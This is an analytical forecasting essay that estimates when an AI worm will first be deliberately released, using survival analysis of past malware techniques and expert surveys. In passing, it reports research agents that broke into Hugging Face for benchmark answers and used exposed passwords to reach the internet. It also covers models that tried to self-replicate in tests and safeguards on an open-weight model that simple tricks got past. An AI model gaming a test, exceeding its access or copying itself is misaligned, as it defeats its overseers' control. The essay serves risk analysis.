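The same argument is less alarming when applied to replication. Hacking into Hugging Face seemed useful for getting ExploitGym's answers, but copying the agent's own weights would not have helped, because OpenAI was already running plenty of copies. OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials and data, and the company still had the research model's weights when it locked them away afterwards.

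Tests of whether models are inclined to replicate have had mixed results. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that models' success on replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts to replicate. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate while managing a group of computers under pressure to keep a service going. Those models had a practical reason to make copies, so accidental replication is most likely where extra copies would help with the task and the agent has the access to make them.

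A person could also release an AI worm on purpose, but they would need a reason to prefer it to existing methods. A worm that takes a week to reach twenty undefended machines would be of little use to a ransomware gang that can already buy access to a company's network. An AI worm might appeal more to a government that wanted to damage many kinds of computer at once. It might also appeal more to a hobbyist, because the model could do much of the programming that amateurs seem to have found too hard in 2017.

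The first demonstration that combined hacking with self-copying was in May 2026. Even if nobody had used the technique in a real attack by December 2026, the lag so far would be only seven months. Ransomware, build tampering and firmware implants all went unused for years longer than that.

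## Turning the record into a forecast

By December 2026 researchers had shown that an AI worm could work, but nobody had publicly confirmed one outside a laboratory. Older techniques give a starting point for estimating how long that will last. Averaging the known lags would leave out censored cases such as Spectre, where no real attack had yet been observed. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. They usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as they were observed.

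### Counting the techniques nobody has used

For attacks, the estimate gives the share of techniques still unused at each age, measured from the first public demonstration. It starts at 100 per cent. Whenever attackers first use a technique, multiply the share by

1 − d/n

where n is the number of techniques still unused and under observation just before that age, and d is the number that attackers first used at that age, which is usually one. A censored technique counts towards n until its present age and then drops out without changing the share.

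| Technique | Years to first use, or years unused so far | Used? | n | Share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro virus | 0.7 | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Fast worm | 1.4 | Yes | 11 | 83% |
| Phone-network theft | 2.1 | Yes | 10 | 75% |
| PC virus | 2.2 | Yes | 9 | 67% |
| Start-up firmware implant | 4 | Yes | 8 | 58% |
| Network worm | 8.5 | Yes | 7 | 50% |
| Spectre | 8.9 | Not yet | 6 | 50% |
| Public-key ransomware | 9.7 | Yes | 5 | 40% |
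| Rowhammer | 11.7 | Not yet | 4 | 40% |
| Blue Pill | 20.3 | Not yet | 3 | 40% |
| Tampering with software builds | 25 | Yes | 2 | 20% |
| Radio covert channel | 28 | Not yet | 1 | 20% |

The ransomware row shows why the censored cases matter. Spectre has been public for only 8.9 years, so nobody knows whether it will still be unused at 9.7 years, and it can't count towards n at that age. That leaves five techniques, including ransomware, so the share falls from 50 per cent to 50 × 4/5, or 40 per cent.

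The median wait is 8.5 years, the age at which the share reaches half. For the eight used techniques alone it is 3.1 years, so leaving out the unused ones would make the typical wait look less than half as long.

Forecasters usually need the *hazard*, a yearly rate equal to the number of first uses divided by the total time that techniques spent unused. Attackers first used four of the twelve techniques within three years. Those four had gone unused for a combined 6.4 years and the other eight for the full three years each, a total of 30.4 technique-years. Four divided by 30.4 is 13 per cent a year. After the third year, attackers first used four more techniques over 92 technique-years, or about 4 per cent a year. At a steady rate h, the chance of a first use within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), so a rate of 13 per cent gives a 23 per cent chance over two years.

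### How much depends on three cases

These figures suggest that attackers either take up a technique early or leave it alone for a long time, but the early peak depends entirely on three doubtful cases. The table uses the most generous interval available for each. It lists eight months for macro viruses, although the demonstration was probably still private when the real virus appeared. For fast worms, it counts from Weaver's calculation to Slammer, although a calculation isn't a demonstration. For PC viruses, it counts from Cohen to Brain, which ignores Elk Cloner.

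Removing all three raises the median from 8.5 to 25 years and lowers the rate in the first three years to just under 4 per cent, slightly below the later rate.

| Selection | Cases | Used | Median | Yearly rate, first three years | Yearly rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12 | 8 | 8.5 years | 13% | 4% |
| Without the three doubtful cases | 9 | 5 | 25 years | 4% | 4% |
| Thompson's self-copying compiler instead of build tampering | 12 | 7 | 8.5 years | 13% | 3% |
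| AI techniques used by people | 7 | 6 | 2.4 years | 34% | 10% |

The last row uses the seven AI techniques with dated demonstrations, from SNAP_R to exploit_agent. Its rate is much higher, partly because the list leaves out many unused techniques. Researchers have published many AI attacks since 2022 that no criminal is known to have tried, but only one of the seven, DeepLocker, has no known criminal use. Kaplan–Meier corrects for techniques too recent to have had a long lag, but not for unused techniques missing from the list.

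The older sample has the same weakness. People remember an attack because somebody used it or because, like Spectre, the research was famous. The sample omits many forgotten conference demonstrations, most of which would lower the rate, and any secret use by spies, which would raise it. Even if the twelve attacks were a random sample, four first uses within three years would fit a true share of anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This is enough to rule out the claims that attackers always follow within months and that they never follow, but not to tell whether the early rate is 4 per cent or 13 per cent.

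### What moves the rate

Whether attackers had an easier method seems to have mattered most. They had one for seven of the twelve techniques: covert channels, build tampering, firmware implants, phone-network theft, Blue Pill, Rowhammer and Spectre. Those seven went unused for a combined 100 years, and three were eventually used in real attacks, a rate of 3 per cent a year. The other five were all used, after a combined 22.5 years, a rate of 22 per cent a year.

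That contrast is exaggerated, because it is easy to think of a substitute for a technique once you know that nobody used it, and because all three doubtful cases are in the faster group. A more cautious comparison is with the rate for all twelve techniques over the whole period, 6.5 per cent a year. The techniques with an easy substitute had a little under half that rate.

The rate also stays low while an enabling condition is missing, as it did for ransomware before botnets and vouchers were available. The number of people who can carry out the attack affects the rate too. One schoolboy wrote Elk Cloner, while a firmware implant that works on many makes of computer needs a well-funded team. The wait can shrink to weeks once the hardest part is public, as it did when EternalBlue leaked.

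Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022) produced a similar list for AI in *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, a study for Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency. They thought that attackers had little reason to use AI while ordinary methods were still profitable, that attackers also lacked the skills and data, and that the technology wasn't ready. They expected this to change if defences made ordinary attacks unprofitable, if open-source attack tools appeared, or if everyday devices could run AI models.

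### How soon open-weight models catch up

For AI attacks, the hard part often becomes public when an open-weight model matches the closed model that was first able to do it. Until then, the closed model's provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Recent estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up mostly fall between four and ten months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail frontier models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released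 nearly seven months earlier. The longer gap is probably more relevant to an agent that has to work through a real network, though AISI considers it weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of this kind.

Other measurements differ by a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the next version, was six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found that the delay since January averaged only four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the best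 closed American models.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its July figures whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests.

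Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Epoch AI's figure suggests that GLM-5.3 is slightly weaker than Mythos, since Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos six or seven months before GLM-5.3 appeared. But Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A criminal doesn't need a model equal to Mythos if a somewhat weaker one can do that.

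So a forecaster should expect a privately run model to manage a kind of attack four to ten months after a closed model first does. The attack then becomes practical for people who need to avoid a provider's monitoring, though it will be longer before anyone uses it. The delay does little to stop attackers who deceive a closed model or steal a paying customer's access, as the Chinese espionage group and a ShinyHunters affiliate did.

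### A forecast for an AI worm

The forecast question is whether, by December 2028, investigators will publicly confirm that somebody deliberately released a worm that runs a language model on machines it has broken into and uses that model to attack other machines. Accidental releases don't count, because the historical rates describe people's choices. A worm that only queries a commercial model doesn't count either, because it is easier to build and may well come first.

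The table starts from the rate for the twelve older techniques in their first three years and adjusts it for the AI worm's circumstances. The multipliers are judgements, and only the first has any numerical support.

| Consideration | Multiply by | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve older techniques | | 13% |
| Attackers have easier methods | 1/2 | 6.6% |
| Few machines can run the model | 2/3 | 4.4% |
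| One person could release it | 2 | 8.8% |
| The hard part is public and getting easier | 3 | 26% |

Criminals already have easier ways into a company's network than a worm, and exploit_agent attacks from its operators' own server without copying itself. The worm therefore belongs with the techniques that have an easy substitute, which halves the rate.

The shortage of suitable machines is an obstacle now but may not last until 2028. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the best models from a year or less before. If that continues, a gaming computer could run a model about as good as Opus 4.6 by early 2027. Zhou and Freeman's work on television boxes also suggests that the shortage may ease. A reduction of one third accounts for an obstacle that exists in 2026 but will probably be much smaller by the end of the period.

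One person with no plan to make money would be enough for an attack, as with many of the early worms, and a model can now do much of the work that amateurs found too hard. The rate doubles rather than rising further because no amateur released a destructive worm in 2017, when the best exploits were publicly available.

The largest adjustment is for how much is already public. The Toronto worm ran on a free model from 2025. The team wrote on the CleverHans blog that it wanted to test whether small, free models were "too weak and unreliable to pose a real threat". The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the worm succeeded about 80 per cent of the time at finding flaws, 53 per cent at exploiting them and 88 per cent at copying itself, or 37 per cent for all three. The team withheld parts of the worm's design, so an imitator would have to fill them in. But GLM-5.3, a much better model than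 the one the team used, appeared within four months. Two major worms appeared within eleven weeks of the 2017 leak, after more than eight years without one. The adjustment here is smaller, a factor of three, because most of the other parts of a worm were easier to get in 2017 than they are for this one.

A rate of 26 per cent a year gives a chance of about 40 per cent over two years. With the same adjustments, starting from the stricter nine cases gives about 15 per cent, and starting from the AI techniques gives about 75 per cent. Most of that range comes from disagreement about the starting rate, which more cases could reduce. The 40 per cent figure is also sensitive to the last adjustment, and falls to 23 per cent if the published research makes the worm only half as much easier as the table assumes.

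All these estimates depend on open-weight models continuing to improve and remaining free to download, and on investigators recognizing such a worm. They are estimates of first use, so a worm that reached five university servers would count. The chance of serious damage is much lower.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack from their parts instead of from history. For each, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success and the damage, and then how AI with a given test score would change each number. AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models. The nine security experts they consulted on one model disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The record of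 lags complements this approach because it is more useful for judging how many people will try, while test scores bear most directly on the chance of success.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The Traficom study was published on 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Aksela and colleagues expected attackers to use AI for phishing and impersonation within two years, and to find flaws and automate campaigns within two to five. They expected self-planning campaigns and autonomous malware to take more than five years. The first two predictions were right. State-backed groups were drafting phishing messages with chatbots by February 2024, and AI did most of the tactical work in the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025. The third prediction was too slow, since Exploit_agent chose and carried out its attacks without a person by November 2026, less than four years after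 the study. Aksela and colleagues also thought an AI-driven worm was unlikely "any time soon". One appeared in a laboratory three and a half years later, but none has yet been seen in the wild.

They got the order right because they asked which stages of an attack already had good AI tools. Their mistakes about the last stage came from two technical assumptions. One was that models were bad at text with strict rules, such as code, which very soon stopped being true. The other was that autonomous malware would have to carry a large model onto the victim's computer. LAMEHUG avoided that by querying a model on somebody else's servers.

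*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was published in April 2025 as part of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It includes a forecast of the "hacking horizon", the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. Dean forecast a horizon of 50 minutes for December 2025 and five hours for December 2026, which means doubling every 4.6 months.

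Later measurements support that pace. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that a similar measure was doubling every eight months, then cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that puts the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus found that two of the best models of February 2026 had a horizon of about three hours for a single expert. Five experts might do the same work in 36 minutes to three hours, depending on how well they could divide it. Dean's forecast implies a little over an hour for that month, which is within that range.

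Dean did less well on AI systems getting out of control. The forecast put the chance that a leading company's best model could copy itself out of its data centre at under 1 per cent in December 2026 and 30 per cent a year later. Nothing known contradicts the first figure, since OpenAI's agents didn't take their weights with them in July. But ten security professionals polled for the forecast thought a model would need to manage tasks that take experts about nine months before it could seize control of its own server. The poll assumed a strongly defended data centre, whereas in July much less capable agents got onto the internet and into another company using passwords left exposed. The respondents may have been right about the data centre, but their answers were a poor guide to the timing of the first serious incident.

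The most detailed survey is the one that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. It had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They had to forecast when access to AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit, the kind that EternalBlue was, in three months of full-time work. The median cybersecurity expert said 2031 and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2029. (In the first round alone the medians were 2032 and 2030.)

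Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The threshold may not have been reached, because none of the exploits Anthropic described met all the criteria for an elite one, and nobody has run the study with moderately skilled hackers. Halstead and Righetti didn't think it had been reached, because nobody had released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards. That reason is much weaker since the release of GLM-5.3.

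Respondents to the same survey also considered a policy of giving selected defenders a powerful model four months before its open-weight release. Most thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months was long enough. Project Glasswing later gave defenders a similar head start of about five months before the release of GLM-5.3.

Respondents also estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The experts' medians were about 12 per cent without further AI progress and 41 per cent if AI had passed the threshold by the end of 2025. The superforecasters' medians were about 5 and 15 per cent. Halstead and Righetti compare these with a historical rate of 13 per cent a year for worms that cause at least $1 billion in damage, based on two such worms since 2009. But those two, WannaCry and NotPetya, came six weeks apart and used the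 same leaked exploit. Counting them as one event would halve the rate and make the superforecasters' estimate of about 5 per cent without further AI progress look more reasonable than the experts' 12 per cent.

Across these forecasts, people who extended a measured trend did better than people who predicted the year a threshold would be reached. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes another example. In early 2025, a team used the trend in scores on a programming benchmark to predict a rise from about 60 to 87 per cent by early 2026, and was largely right. The Forum therefore considers the latest models' hacking ability to be on trend, while AISI calls the April models some of the largest jumps it has seen. Both can be true, because steady improvement can look sudden when models become able to do a task that was just too hard for them before, as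 may have happened with the Firefox exploits.

### Is old malware a fair comparison?

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, commenting in Live Science on Palisade's experiment, called it "more a worm with a planner attached". On that view, an AI worm is the next in a line of worms that began at Xerox and includes Slammer, and anyone thinking of releasing one must decide, as before, whom to attack, how to profit and whether an easier method would work. The AI crimes of 2025 and 2026 fit this view fairly well, because most of the criminals were doing the same things as before, but faster.

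Guan and colleagues argue that AI worms are "a fundamentally new threat", because no single patch would stop one. If they are right, past worms are a poor guide to how much damage AI worms would do. But their argument is about what happens after a release, and it doesn't show that anyone will release a worm sooner.

A better reason to distrust the old record on timing is that AI demonstrations improve without anyone working on them. A criminal who read about Young and Yung's virus in 1996 still had to build it, and the paper was no more help five years later. Palisade's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months because Anthropic released better general-purpose models. In the older cases, a technique that had gone unused for three years was no more likely to be used in the fourth, and perhaps less likely. An unused AI technique could easily become more likely to be used each year,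 until defenders catch up.

Defenders might catch up fairly quickly. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to raise the risk from worms mainly in the first two weeks to three months after a model's release, because attackers can write exploits faster than people install patches. After that, software companies can use the same models to find flaws before releasing their products. The risk would then rise for a short period after each big advance, instead of staying at the steady rate the calculation assumes.

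The comparison with malware is weakest for accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which can happen without a motivated criminal. For these, a forecaster should watch what the newest models can do and how securely companies test them.

The old record is still useful for forecasting deliberate attacks, mainly as a check on the belief that anything possible will happen immediately. But its rates come from techniques that changed slowly, so a forecast for an AI attack goes out of date much faster. Zhou and Freeman expect that by the end of 2026, a model that fits on a household device will be able to do what GLM-5.2 did in their tests. The 40 per cent estimate for the AI worm would need revising as soon as that happened.
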